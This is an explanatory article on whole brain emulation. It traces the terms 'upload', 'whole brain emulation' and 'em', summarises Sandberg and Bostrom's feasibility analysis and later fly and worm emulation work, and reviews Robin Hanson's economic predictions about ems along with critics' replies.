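# Whole brain emulation and "ems" as the first vocabulary for digital minds

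## What "upload", "whole brain emulation" and "em" mean, and where the words came from

Whole brain emulation means copying a particular brain into software. Engineers would scan the brain in fine detail, build a model of its parts and their connections, and run the model on a computer. If the scan and the model were good enough, the program would behave in essentially the same way as the original brain. It would remember what the person remembered and answer questions much as that person would have. Nobody has done this with a human brain, and the technology remains almost entirely theoretical.

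For several decades, most people who wrote about minds in computers meant minds copied from brains, and they had three main names for the idea. "Upload" is the oldest, and was used by science-fiction writers and transhumanists, people who hope to use technology to get past the limits of human biology. A neuroscientist introduced "whole brain emulation" around 2000, and an economist introduced "em" in 2008. Many writers use the three terms interchangeably, but the terms carry different assumptions, some of which matter when discussing AI systems that weren't copied from a brain.

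### Upload

The idea is older than its names. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, trace it to the scientist J. D. Bernal, who in 1929 imagined people living more or less for ever by replacing their brain cells with synthetic ones. SF Encyclopedia's *Upload* lists an early fictional example, the 1943 story "Ghost", in which a suicidal man's despair is imprinted on a supercomputer. In Arthur C. Clarke's *The City and the Stars* (1956), a central computer stores the minds of a city's inhabitants and repeatedly puts them into new bodies. By Sandberg and Bostrom's account, the first careful technical analysis was a 1989 report by Ralph Merkle. It detailed how to process brain samples in parallel with electron microscopes and image-analysis software, and Merkle predicted that a complete analysis of the brain's cellular wiring was "only a few decades away". The roboticist Hans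 Moravec had already brought the idea to a wider public in *Mind Children* (1988), where software replaces a conscious brain one neuron (nerve cell) at a time. Philosophers such as John Searle and Derek Parfit also used similar cases, mostly as thought experiments.

It is unclear who first used "upload" to mean transferring a mind to a computer. In a mailing-list reply, *Re: Uplifting isn't Uploading, right?*, Sandberg (1997) quoted the entry from his own "transhuman dictionary". He called the origin uncertain but thought the word obviously came from computing, where to upload meant to load data into a mainframe. In his entry, to upload is to transfer a person's consciousness and mental structure from a biological medium to an electronic one, and an upload is the person who results. "Downloading" was a variant, used mainly for a move to a slower or less spacious machine. The entry assumes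 that "strong AI" is true, meaning that a suitable program really can have a mind.

"Upload" was an awkward word for moving a mind, because uploading a file leaves the original in place and creates a copy elsewhere. Huang (1997), in *proposal: "transference" as a replacement term for "uploading"*, objected that a "facsimile program" of himself running in a computer would not be immortality; he wanted his selfhood to move into the machine. His replacement word did not catch on, but his complaint was reasonable. "Upload" can mean that a person has moved or that a copy of the person now exists, and the existence of a copy does not obviously imply that the person has moved. Moravec's neuron-by-neuron replacement appeals to some people because it seems to avoid this problem. Sandberg and Bostrom grant that it might ease fears about losing consciousness or identity, but they doubt that it would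 come first, since the equipment would have to scan a living, changing brain while connecting seamlessly with it.

In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) gave "upload" a more exact meaning. He imagined that brain scientists had learned to pick out small units of the brain, such as single cells, clusters of cells, or synapses, the junctions where neurons signal to each other. The scientists would also know how each kind of unit changes its internal state in response to the signals it receives. They would then take a real brain apart and record every unit, its current state and its connections. Hanson used "upload" for the resulting computer model, which would give the same sorts of outputs as the brain for the same inputs, even if it missed some of the detail. He thought that good enough models of the units must exist, because ordinary physics and biochemistry are finite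 and local and because brain states survive small disturbances, but he allowed that they might be hard to find.

Hanson compared this with "porting" software, which means moving a program to a new language or machine. A programmer can port a program without understanding how it works, as long as they understand the language it is written in. Hanson thought artificial intelligence was closer to writing a new program from scratch. The essay's title refers to the possibility that copying a brain will succeed before designing an intelligence does. This could happen if intelligence is very hard to design, because people may then have computers as powerful as a brain long before they know how to program them to be intelligent.

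Some two decades later, Horgan interviewed Hanson in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, and Hanson gave a slightly different version of the comparison. To run an old program on a new computer, you can watch the program, guess how it works and write a new one based on your guess. Or you can write an emulator, which makes the new computer respond to the program as the old one did. This comparison is more precise than the first, because porting usually involves changing the program, while an emulator leaves the program alone and imitates the old machine.

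Both versions of the comparison are weak because neurons, unlike computers, have no manual. Someone writing an emulator for an old computer can usually look up what each instruction does, because an engineer designed it and documented it. The brain's counterpart to the instruction set is the way each type of cell processes signals, and researchers have to discover that by experiment. Hanson told Horgan that emulation needs cheap computers, brain scans with enough spatial and chemical resolution, and models of every kind of brain cell, and that none of these was good enough yet. The comparison shows why copying might require less understanding than designing does, but not how much less.

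It also allows for only two ways to make a digital mind, copying one or writing one. AI developers have since had most of their success with a third, training a system on data, which fits neither description well.

### Whole brain emulation

Randal Koene, a computational neuroscientist, says that he proposed the term "whole brain emulation" in 2000, and Singularity Weblog's *Randal Koene* credits him with coining it on his website, MindUploading.org. Two documents from the time fit that date, though neither rules out an earlier use by somebody else. den Otter (2000), in *minduploading.org*, a mailing-list message of 18 March, pointed readers to the site as the home of the "Whole Brain Emulation research project". MURG's *Bulletin on the Status of Mind Uploading*, which Koene sent to the Mind Uploading Research Group, asked readers how they could help develop whole brain emulation.

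The older name remained in the titles of the website, the group and the bulletin. The site's introduction, as den Otter quoted it, presented mind uploading as a matter of survival and longevity. The new term added a technical claim about how the copy would work. Koene later compared it to "emulating a Macintosh on a PC", in a remark to *Popular Science* quoted in McGill University's *Uploading humanity to a computer*.

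In May 2007 the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, held a workshop on the subject. Koene, Merkle and Hanson took part. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, who worked at the institute, expanded the workshop's background paper into the 2008 report, and most later writers rely on their definitions.

Sandberg and Bostrom take "emulation" from computer science and set it against "simulation". A simulation reproduces a system's outward results. An emulation also reproduces the internal process that leads to them, at some suitable level of description. A footnote in their report makes this precise. Let x(t) be the state of a system at time t, I its input and O its output. One rule, f, produces the next state, and another, g, turns the state into output:

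x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t))

Suppose a second system has state X and rules F and G. It simulates the first if, given nearly the same starting state and the same inputs, it produces nearly the same outputs. It emulates the first only if F is the same rule as f once the two systems' states are paired one to one. A program that looked up a pocket calculator's answers in an enormous table would simulate the calculator, but to emulate it, the program would have to go through the same steps as the calculator.

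An emulation of a brain probably could not meet the strict definition. Even a network of three neurons can behave chaotically, which means that two copies with a minute difference at the start will behave more and more differently. But real brains work despite being full of noise, so Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a softer standard, under which the model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's noise. Nobody could then tell the emulation's behaviour from something the original might have done. This standard is weaker than what people sometimes understand by the word "copy", since an emulation of you could meet it without predicting what you will do next Tuesday.

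For the rest of their report they use a simpler definition, in which an emulation is a one-to-one model with all of a system's relevant properties and a simulation has only some of them. Whether a model counts as an emulation then depends largely on which properties are relevant. Their example is a computer emulator, a program that lets a new machine run software written for an old one. It reproduces the old machine's processor, memory, and input and output, because those determine what happens to the stored information. It ignores the electronics inside the components. Engineers could perhaps model those too, but that would make the emulator less efficient and add little that its users want.

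The right amount of detail also depends on the purpose. If you only want the result of a calculation, the emulator can do the arithmetic directly on the new machine's processor and skip the old operating system's routines. If you want to reproduce a visual effect that came from analogue video circuits, you may need to simulate the electronics closely. Engineers emulating an old computer can find the right level of detail by trial and error, checking the results on the screen. How much detail a brain emulation needs is an open scientific question, and Sandberg and Bostrom spend much of their report on it.

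Sandberg and Bostrom base their view that emulation is possible in principle on the physical Church-Turing thesis. The thesis holds that a Turing machine, an idealised general-purpose computer, can compute any function that a physical process can compute. If a brain's activity amounts to computing a function, then a computer should be able to compute it too. Sandberg and Bostrom add that this does not make the computation feasible.

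They also distinguish three things that people tend to lump together as "uploads". A brain emulator is software, possibly with special hardware, that models the states and workings of a brain in fairly fine detail. A mind emulation is a brain emulator detailed and correct enough to produce "the phenomenological effects of a mind", by which they presumably mean conscious experience. A person emulation is a mind emulation of one particular mind. On these definitions, somebody could build a working brain emulator and people could still disagree about whether it was a mind emulation.

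Sandberg's own usage had shifted by 2008. His 1997 dictionary entry included the transfer of consciousness in the meaning of "upload". The 2008 report's basic description of whole brain emulation requires only that the model behave like the original brain, and the Oxford workshop deliberately set aside theory of mind, identity and ethics. Hanson had taken a similar approach in 1994. He wrote that some people would doubt that an upload felt anything, but many would believe it did, because it would have to act that way. Focusing on behavior made emulation much easier to discuss as an engineering project, but left open whether an upload would feel anything.

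### Em

The word "em" came out of an argument in the comments of a blog. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints a series of posts from late 2008 in which Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about whether an AI could improve itself very quickly, or "foom". On 22 November, Hanson described the AI scenario he said he understood best, a race between investors to build the first whole brain emulations, which he called "bots".

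The commenters were soon arguing about slavery. Hanson added a passage from an earlier article of his that used the word "robots" and listed several legal positions they might have, from slaves to free minds who rent their bodies. In a comment that Yudkowsky quotes, Hanson said he was sure these beings would have some short name other than "human", and asked, "If not 'bots,' how about 'ems'?" Yudkowsky accepted but asked what was wrong with "uploads". Hanson did not answer him in his printed replies. Elsewhere in the thread on Overcoming Bias, the blog that hosted the debate, a comment already uses the phrase "this em case" without explaining "em". No earlier use of "em" in this sense has been found, though one may exist.

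Yudkowsky's larger objection was that whole brain emulations, or ems, belong to the "modified-human family" and not to the AI family. He wrote that they would have human strengths and troubles. They would resent exploitation, might slowly go insane, and would be hard for anything short of a superhuman intelligence to modify. Hanson had described companies trying one shortcut after another to make emulation cheaper and checking each time that the bot "stayed sane". Yudkowsky replied that if ems are people, this process involves torture and murder, and an economist ought at least to mention it. Hanson answered that he had not been making ethical claims, that he would prefer ems to be free, and that he saw nothing obviously unethical in testing shortcuts on a willing em or on oneself.

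Yudkowsky and Hanson seem to have been sorting ems by different features. Yudkowsky went by the origin of the mind, which for an em is a human being. Hanson was more interested in how ems would affect an economy, where a worker that runs on a computer has a lot in common with any other intelligent machine. He did not dispute that ems inherit from humans, and told Horgan that they would get their desires from the "spaghetti code that evolution gave humans", whereas programmers can write the desires of other software explicitly. Yet in *The Age of Em*, his 2016 book on the subject, Hanson presents ems as robots, if recognisably human ones. The page advertising the book invites readers to train an em for a job and then "copy it a million times".

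People who use the older term "upload" are usually thinking of the transfer and whether the person survives it. "Whole brain emulation", which is also older than "em", emphasizes the engineering. "Em" refers to somebody who already exists and has work to do.

A broader term, "digital mind", now covers any mind that runs on a computer, whether it began as a copy of a brain or as a trained model, an AI system that gets its abilities from training on data. Some authors use it only for systems that have subjective experience. Much of the argument about digital minds concerns their moral status, meaning whether their interests count morally for their own sake. Yudkowsky's classification of ems as modified humans comes close to settling that question for them in advance, since a modified human is still a human. Anyone who shares Huang's worry that a copy of you would not be you could still agree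 with Yudkowsky, because the copy may be a person in its own right.

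## Sandberg and Bostrom's case that a brain can be copied without being understood

Most of the 2008 report concerns whether engineers could copy a brain. Sandberg and Bostrom work from the hypothesis that engineers could do this without knowing how a brain produces thought. As in Hanson's 1994 account, they would need a record of one brain's parts and connections, and local update rules that specify how each part changes from moment to moment. The behaviour of the whole brain would result from that of its parts.

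Suppose a brain combines an object's features into one concept by having groups of neurons fire in rhythm. If the rhythm comes from the properties of the neurons and their connections, a correct model of those will also produce the rhythm, even if its builders didn't know about it.

Sandberg and Bostrom grant that the builders of an emulation would have to know which data to collect, how each kind of component works, and enough about behaviour to notice when the model is going wrong. But the builders would not need to explain how the components together produce intelligence or consciousness.

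### Scanning, interpretation and simulation

Whole brain emulation needs three capabilities. The first is scanning, in which technicians preserve a brain chemically, cut it into very thin slices and image each slice under a microscope. The second is image interpretation, in which software corrects distortions, traces each neuron from slice to slice, finds the synapses, and estimates quantities such as how strongly each synapse acts on the next cell. The third is simulation, in which a computer runs the resulting model together with a simulated body and surroundings.

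One of the largest uncertainties is in interpreting the scans. An electron microscope shows the shape of a synapse well but little of its chemistry, and the chemistry affects what the synapse does. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest testing whether shape is enough by scanning a piece of nervous system whose function researchers already know and seeing whether they can recover that function from the images.

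The model also has to leave out some detail. By the report's estimate, following every molecule in a human brain would take about 10^43 operations per second, far beyond any practical computer. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore assume scale separation, meaning that above some level of detail, the brain's behaviour does not depend on what happens at finer levels. Lasers have scale separation, so physicists can predict how a laser's light grows and decays without tracking each atom. Turbulent fluids lack it because small eddies affect large ones, and a model that ignores the small eddies gives wrong results.

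Nobody knows what level of detail a brain simulation needs before it can leave out the smaller processes underneath. Sandberg and Bostrom mention experiments in which stimulating a single neuron influenced an animal's sensory decisions, so averaging over many neurons is risky. It might be enough to simulate each synapse with a simple rule in place of its chemistry, or the simulation might have to track concentrations of molecules. If there is no level below which the details can be left out, they accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible.

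Their other assumptions seem less demanding. Brain activity must be computable, or any uncomputable part must have no effect on behaviour. Researchers must be able to understand the components well enough to model them, and someone must be able to build a large enough computer. The model must also work without most of the body.

Sandberg and Bostrom define success in stages:

| Criterion | What it requires |
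|---|---|
| 1a. Parts list | An inventory of the objects at some size scale, with their properties and interactions |
| 1b. Complete scan | A high-resolution 3D scan of a whole brain |
| 2. Brain database | The scan and the parts list combined, with an entry for each object in the brain |
| 3. Functional brain emulation | A running model with a substantial range of basic brain activity, such as a waking state or slow-wave sleep |
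| 4. Species generic brain emulation | The full range of behaviour and learning typical of the species |
| 5. Individual brain emulation | Activity characteristic of one particular brain, with most of its memories and skills |
| 6a. Social role-fit emulation | The ability to fill a social role, such as an ordinary human job |
| 6b. Mind emulation | Conscious experience of the same kind the original brain would have had |
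| 6c. Personal identity emulation | A true continuation of the original person |

Sandberg and Bostrom set aside 6a, 6b and 6c as poorly understood and hard to test, and mainly examine criteria 1 to 5. Their forecast of how soon a human brain emulation will be possible is therefore about activity, behaviour and memory. Someone who hopes to survive by uploading needs 6c, and probably 6b as well. The report does not estimate when either might happen or whether reaching criterion 5 would be enough.

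### How much detail, and what it would cost

A version of a scale that John Fiala proposed at the workshop has eleven levels of detail. Level 1 contains only abstract information-processing modules, as in early AI programs. Level 2 has brain regions and their connections, and level 3 has populations of neurons with average activity. Level 4 models individual neurons and the spikes they send each other. Level 5 divides each neuron into small compartments and tracks their voltages, currents and ion channels, the pores that let charged particles through the cell's membrane. Level 6 adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters and of the chemicals involved in metabolism. Levels 7 to 9 cover the amount of each protein, its state and its location in the cell. Level 10 follows single molecules, and level 11 is quantum mechanics.

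Models lower on this scale generally require less understanding of the brain but more computing power. The basic mechanics of molecules are well understood, but no foreseeable computer could simulate every molecule in a brain. A model of whole brain regions would need little computing power, but writing one would require knowing what each region computes. So whether a brain can be copied without being understood depends partly on how much computing power is available.

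In an informal poll, the workshop's participants mostly favoured levels 4 to 6. Two were more optimistic about coarser models, and two thought that early emulations might need some elements from levels 8 and 9. The consensus was that levels 4 to 6 would require scanning at a resolution of 5×5×50 nanometres, meaning slices 50 nanometres thick with image points 5 nanometres apart. The thinnest axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output, can be 50 nanometres across or less and could be lost in a coarser image. The poll is weak evidence because it records the guesses of a small group whom the organisers had invited to discuss how to emulate a brain.

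Sandberg and Bostrom then estimate the computing power each level needs. For level 5 they assume 10^15 compartments in a human brain, or about 10,000 per neuron. Each compartment takes about 10^3 operations per time step, and there are 10^4 steps in a second:

10^15 × 10^3 × 10^4 = 10^22 operations per second

They date this by extending two trends in the processing power a dollar buys, which grows tenfold every 6.4 years for ordinary commercial computers and every 3.7 years for supercomputers. Raising the budget from $1 million to $1 billion buys a thousand times as much power, or three tenfold steps, which brings the date forward by 19.1 years on the first trend and 11.1 years on the second.

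| | Commodity trend, $1 million | Commodity trend, $1 billion | Supercomputer trend, $1 million | Supercomputer trend, $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 5 (10^22) | 2068 | about 2049 | 2033 | about 2022 |
| Level 6 (10^25) | 2087 | about 2068 | 2044 | about 2033 |

Sandberg and Bostrom's "rough conclusion" is that human brain emulation should be possible before mid-century if electrophysiological models (level 5) are enough. A $1 million machine would be powerful enough by then only on the supercomputer trend. A $1 billion machine would be powerful enough on either trend, though only just on the commodity trend. If level 6 is necessary, even a $1 billion machine would not be powerful enough until almost two decades after mid-century on the commodity trend.

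These dates estimate when a sufficiently powerful computer would become affordable. Sandberg and Bostrom give no such dates for scanning a brain or learning the update rules. They note that the technologies specific to emulation, such as scanning large volumes and measuring function from images, are the hardest to forecast because few researchers work on them and commercial demand is low. "Before mid-century" is best read as an estimate of when computing hardware would stop being the obstacle.

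### What researchers had mapped and simulated by 2026

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) reviewed the field 17 years later in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* and estimated much lower computing needs. They put a mouse brain at around 10^14 operations per second, which a single modern graphics processor can supply, although it lacks the one to two terabytes of memory the model would need. The 2008 figure for level 5, scaled down to a mouse brain by number of synapses, is about 10^19. Most of this 100,000-fold gap arises because the 2025 estimates use at most five compartments per neuron where the 2008 estimate used about 10,000, a difference that persists mainly because nobody has established how much detail is necessary.

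Sandberg and Bostrom had expected the main constraints to be computing power and funding for large scanning facilities. A summary published with the later review, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), instead identifies the shortage of good experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of reconstructing one neuron fell from about $16,500 for the first worm map to roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. Recording living brains is harder than mapping dead ones, and no method has yet captured individual spikes from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal at once. Researchers can take as long as they need to image a dead brain, but they may never be able to record a live mammal's brain completely. For large brains they will probably have to infer function from structure, which was the uncertain step in the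 2008 plan and remains unsolved.

Researchers published the wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, in 1986, but that map alone has not been enough to emulate the worm. Zanichelli and colleagues describe simulations that crawl, including one that reproduces the worm's zigzag movement. But nobody has a large-scale recording of activity across its whole nervous system, and direct electrical measurements cover only a small subset of its ion channels. Researchers have therefore had a complete scan (criterion 1b) for decades but still lack the full database of criterion 2, and their simulations reproduce too few behaviours to meet criterion 4.

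Progress on the fruit fly has been faster. In 2024 the FlyWire project published a connectome of an adult female's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and over 50 million synapses, after 33 person-years of human proofreading. Philip Shiu, who later co-wrote the 2025 review, and colleagues built a running model from this map. Every neuron follows the same simple rule, adding up its inputs, leaking some of the total away, and firing when it reaches a threshold. The strength of each connection depends on its number of synapses, and its sign depends on whether they excite or inhibit. Shiu's team adjusted only one number, a scaling factor for all the synapses, until activating the sugar-sensing neurons drove a feeding neuron to about 80% of its maximum rate. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the model then correctly predicted 91% of 164 experimental results, mostly about feeding and grooming.

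That is impressive for such a simple model, and it is the best evidence so far that wiring alone carries a lot of information about function. But the model probably fails criterion 3. Its neurons are silent until stimulated, while a real brain is always active. It also omits most chemical signalling between neurons and does not learn.

In March 2026 the chief executive of the startup Eon Systems announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." The company's video showed a virtual fly walking to food, grooming and eating. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gives a more modest account. The team, which included Shiu, connected his brain model to existing models of the fly's visual system and body. Every 15 milliseconds, events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons in the brain model, and the program reads a few of the neurons that carry commands to the body.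 Controllers already built into the body's software, some trained to imitate real flies, then move the legs. The team set the links between brain and body partly by hand, and describes the visual activity in the video as "decorative" because it has little effect on behaviour.

Preserving Hope's *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that a short script (groom if dusty, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) could replace the connectome and produce much the same video. This seems right, so the video is not evidence that the brain model works. Shiu's earlier model already met every criterion that Eon's fly meets.

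A newer map covers a male fly's whole central nervous system, about 166,000 neurons, including the nerve cord that Eon's model lacked. After its release, hobbyists connected it to video games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined the demonstrations with available code and found that most did not run a full loop from sensation to movement through the connectome. The one that played the rhythm game Beat Saber had learned a single track and did not generalise to others.

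Mammals are much further behind. The largest dense map of mouse brain, published in 2025, covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. That is 0.2% of the brain, and people have proofread only a small fraction of the mapped neurons. A human sample of similar size is about a millionth of a brain. Both scans are partial and do not meet even criterion 1b. Zanichelli and colleagues also describe simulations that approach the scale of a human brain, but these use simplified neurons to test computing feasibility and do not copy any particular brain.

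In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom saw no obstacle to attempting an invertebrate emulation immediately, but eighteen years later nobody has completed one. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* suggests that emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade, at a cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. The Allen Institute, a research organisation that contributed an author to the review, says human emulation is "likely a few decades away". On that view it is still possible by mid-century, but the case for that date now depends much more on neuroscience than on the price of computers.

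### Whether some detail can safely be ignored

*What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists, some of them memory specialists. Of these, 70.5% agreed that long-term memories are maintained mainly by the pattern of connections between neurons and the strengths of the synapses. They did not agree on which specific features or scales are critical, so opinion is much less settled on how finely a brain would have to be scanned. According to Gizmodo, they gave an average probability of 40% that a human brain could one day be emulated.

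Some medical evidence also suggests that memory does not need continuous brain activity. *Structural brain preservation* points to operations in which surgeons cool a patient until the brain's electrical activity stops, without major harm to long-term memory or personality. This supports the idea that a static scan could capture what matters. It does not show that the connections alone are enough, since the patient also keeps the molecules in each synapse.

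Some critics doubt that any convenient cut-off exists. Timothy Lee, whom Hanson quotes in Overcoming Bias' *Signal Mappers Decouple*, points out that a brain, unlike a computer, has no specification. Modellers therefore have to guess what to leave out, and Lee expects their small errors to grow as errors do in a long-range weather forecast.

The physicist Richard Jones makes a related objection, which Hanson quotes in Overcoming Bias' *Reply to Jones on Ems*. Chip designers keep a chip's digital operations separate from its physics. In a brain, processing information changes the shapes of molecules, which physically changes the synapses. Jones concludes that the basic unit of biological computing is the molecule, which would move emulation towards levels of detail that no foreseeable computer could run.

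Hanson replies that evolution had to solve the same problem as the chip designers. A brain processes signals, and a signal processor has to keep a reliable relation between its inputs and outputs. Because a brain has far more physical detail than signal, it will work only if most of that detail does not disturb the signal. Weather has no such function, and nothing has shaped it to protect its large-scale patterns from small disturbances. Hanson points out that people still function after a knock on the head or a moderate dose of drugs that interfere with neurotransmitters. He also cites artificial ears, which 200,000 people had at the time and which work without modelling the ear's biology in detail. In reply to Jones, he adds that engineers already have chips that rewire themselves and that randomness is easy to imitate.

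The general point is good and makes some degree of scale separation likely, but it doesn't establish at which level. The examples are also weaker than they look. An artificial ear sends a signal to a living brain, which can adapt to it, whereas an emulation has to replace the part that adapts, and a drugged brain still has all its molecular machinery running.

Hanson also accepts a lower standard for emulation than many people who want to be uploaded. He told Lee that an emulation equivalent to a person on mild drugs would be good enough for most jobs, which is roughly criterion 6a. Lee objected that Hanson had changed his position, since finding the brain's important signals requires understanding in some detail how it works. Hanson answered that researchers need only a decent signal-processing model of each type of cell. That is close to Sandberg and Bostrom's position. Building those models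 would still take a lot of understanding, though not a theory of thought.

The animal results partly support both sides. Shiu's fly model did well while ignoring nearly everything inside the neuron, as Hanson would predict. In the worm, however, researchers activated neurons one at a time and measured the effect on others across 23,433 pairs. Zanichelli and colleagues report that signals often did not follow the paths expected from the wiring, because neurons also communicate by releasing chemicals outside their synapses. This finding counts against relying on a wiring map alone, but it does not prove Jones right about molecules, since a level 6 model might capture this kind of signaling.

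One of Sandberg and Bostrom's milestones could be adapted into a more decisive experiment. Researchers would train a snail or an insect, scan its brain, build an emulation, and check whether the emulation had kept the trained response. They would have to fix the update rules beforehand, using other animals, so that they could not adjust the model until it produced that response. They could then run the emulation at several levels of detail. If adding detail beyond some level stopped improving the match with the living animal, that would be good evidence of scale separation in that brain. If leaving out finer detail always increased the errors, Lee and Jones would have a much stronger case. A success would be easier to interpret than a failure, which might come from a poor scan or a badly measured synapse.

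No one has done this yet. According to the neuroscience podcast Brain Inspired, the Aspirational Neuroscience group is offering a $100,000 prize for passing a smaller test, which is to read one nontrivial memory from a static map of an animal's synapses. In one respect this requires more than emulation does, because the winner has to understand how the memory is stored, while someone emulating the brain would only have to copy it.

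## Hanson's account of how ems would live and work

Hanson's economic argument also assumes that engineers can copy a brain without knowing how it thinks. They could then produce as many skilled workers as they have computers for, but they couldn't easily design better ones. In 1994 Hanson worked out what this would do to wages, and in *The Age of Em* he extended the argument to a whole society.

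### Why copying would push wages down

In the 1994 essay, Hanson imagines an upload who works as a contract lawyer. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her, and she doesn't care either way about having more people like herself around. She would keep her job, her spouse and her possessions, and the copy would start with nothing. Hanson thinks she might agree if she expected the copy to find its life worth living, which requires an income above some minimum. The copy could start in debt for the price of its computer and body, as long as its wages covered the repayments on top of that minimum.

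The same reasoning applies to each further copy. Each one adds to the supply of lawyers and lowers the wage, and she stops agreeing to be copied only when the wage reaches her minimum. Other uploads may refuse or hold out for better pay, but that makes little difference when a willing upload can supply any number of trained workers. Hanson's argument requires only enough willing uploads that they can't conspire to keep wages up. The wage then falls to about the lowest that any capable upload lawyer will accept, and a large fraction of all contract lawyers are copies of that one person.

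Suppose, using invented figures, that the hardware for one upload costs $10,000 a year to rent, including power. Ann needs another $2,000 a year to find life worth living, so her minimum income is $12,000. Bob, an equally good lawyer, has a minimum income of $30,000. Human contract lawyers earn $100,000 a year.

| Market wage | Left after hardware | Who agrees to another copy |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $90,000 | Ann and Bob |
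| $30,000 | $20,000 | Only Ann, since Bob has reached his minimum |
| $12,000 | $2,000 | Nobody, since Ann has reached hers |

Now suppose there were initially 1,000 human lawyers, and that clients will hire 50,000 lawyers at $12,000 each. The human lawyers lose up to $100 million a year. Clients save $88 million on the work they were already buying. They also get the work of 49,000 more lawyers, and if the value of that work falls evenly from $100,000 to $12,000 per lawyer, they gain roughly another $2.2 billion. Clients gain much more than the human lawyers lose, but the lawyers aren't guaranteed a share of those gains.

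Hanson's general claim was about total wealth, meaning the market value of everything people own, including their ability to earn. An ordinary person's ability to earn would lose value, but shares in firms that lend to uploads would gain. He therefore advised readers to diversify their assets. If politicians had to act, he preferred taxing uploads and copying and compensating the losers to a ban. He admitted that political systems often fail to find such deals. Someone who owns nothing except the ability to work would depend entirely on such a deal.

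Hanson agrees that few people today would accept Ann's terms, but he expects copying to change who the typical person is. Lenders would look for capable people who value life even when it is hard, and copies of those people would soon make up most of the population. Uploads who dislike copying would become a smaller share of the population. Those who copy themselves for pleasure would eventually decline too, because uploads who earn the best return on each copy would win in the long run. Some people would regard the deletion of a recent copy as a death, while others would compare it to forgetting a party after drinking too much. Hanson expects the second attitude to spread in the same way.

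### The world of *The Age of Em*

In the 2016 book, Hanson applies this kind of reasoning to nearly everything. He assumes that emulations have become cheap and works out what standard results from economics, physics and other fields imply about a world with them. He told Fitch, in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, that he describes the new era once it has settled down because the transition would be harder to analyse, and that he assumes competitive markets with little regulation for simplicity. He also assumes that ems are hard to modify. Their owners can switch them on and off, copy them, erase them and change their speed, but can make only a limited range of "tweaks" to their minds. This assumption lets him use findings about humans to predict how ems would behave.

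The blogger Scott Alexander quotes a typical example of Hanson's reasoning in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*. Mental fatigue lowers a person's performance by about 0.1% a minute, and rest restores about 1% a minute, so people need breaks for about a tenth of the working day, with no more than an hour or two between them. Hanson infers that employers will divide much em work into tasks of about an hour and give many of these to "spurs", copies that start work rested and end or retire when it is done. Spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three, although anything a spur learns is usually lost.

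Once about 1,000 people have become ems and engineers have found about 1,000 useful tweaks, Hanson expects nearly all wages to fall to within a factor of four of the cost of the hardware they run on. Most wages would go to the 1,000 most productive "clans", each made up of all the copies of one person. Employers would often copy whole teams, whose members would mostly socialise with each other and end or retire together. Ems would work perhaps 12 hours of each subjective day, but in comfortable virtual surroundings, without hunger or illness.

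The cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed, from a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed. Hanson assumes a typical em runs at a thousand times human speed. Alexander points out that an hour's flight would feel like about forty days to such an em. Ems would therefore crowd into a few dense cities. Cooling pipes would fill about half the volume of these cities, and some of the hardware would run at close to the boiling point of water.

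Hanson expects the economy to double every few weeks or months, and assumes one month for most of the book. One reason is that today's factories can produce their own weight in similar machines in one to three months, and in an em economy factories could make workers as quickly as they make machines. The era might last only a year or two on the calendar but feel like thousands of years to a fast em. Humans could no longer earn wages, but because they would have owned everything at the start, as a group they could live on their investments, much as retired people do now.

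### How seriously to take the details

Hanson puts the chance that the whole picture is right at less than one in a thousand. He also writes, in a passage Alexander quotes, that his analysis should usefully inform at least 30% of future situations if his main assumptions hold, and at least 10% even without that condition. These estimates are compatible because a forecast with hundreds of details may be useful even though some of them are almost certainly wrong.

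Hanson defended the detail to Fitch by saying that he rarely combines several uncertain predictions to reach another, so readers can reject one and keep most of the book. He compares his method to that of economic historians, who use theory to fill in what the documents leave out. This defence works well for his two pages on how ems might swear, but less well for his assumptions about who will become an em and how much anyone can alter ems, because so many of his other predictions depend on those assumptions.

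Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's, made ten criticisms on Econlib. In one, he asked why employers wouldn't mostly copy the most "robot-like" humans, workaholics with little personal life who serve without complaint. In an answer that Hanson posted in *My Questions For Bryan* on Overcoming Bias, Caplan said that if employers did this and treated the copies as slaves, at least 90% of the book's details would be wrong.

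In *Caplan on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that people have varied widely in how hard they work and how much they submit to a boss. Men in the United States, France and Germany averaged 68 to 75 hours of work a week between about 1820 and 1850, and we still use our knowledge of people today to understand them. Ems could be somewhat more docile than modern workers and still be similar enough for that knowledge to apply. This answers Caplan if selection is moderate. But the lawyer's story suggests that a very small number of unusual people could fill most of the jobs, and a comparison with ordinary workers of the past doesn't show how unusual they would be.

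Caplan called the growth forecast the book's "single craziest claim". He argued that zoning rules alone could slow an economy that would otherwise double every month, and so could shortages of natural resources. Hanson answered that similar obstacles must have delayed farming and industry, but people eventually overcame them, and the first city or nation to do so again might quickly dominate the world. Caplan replied that monthly doubling means overcoming an accelerating series of bottlenecks, and he put the odds of it at one in a million even if ems arrived.

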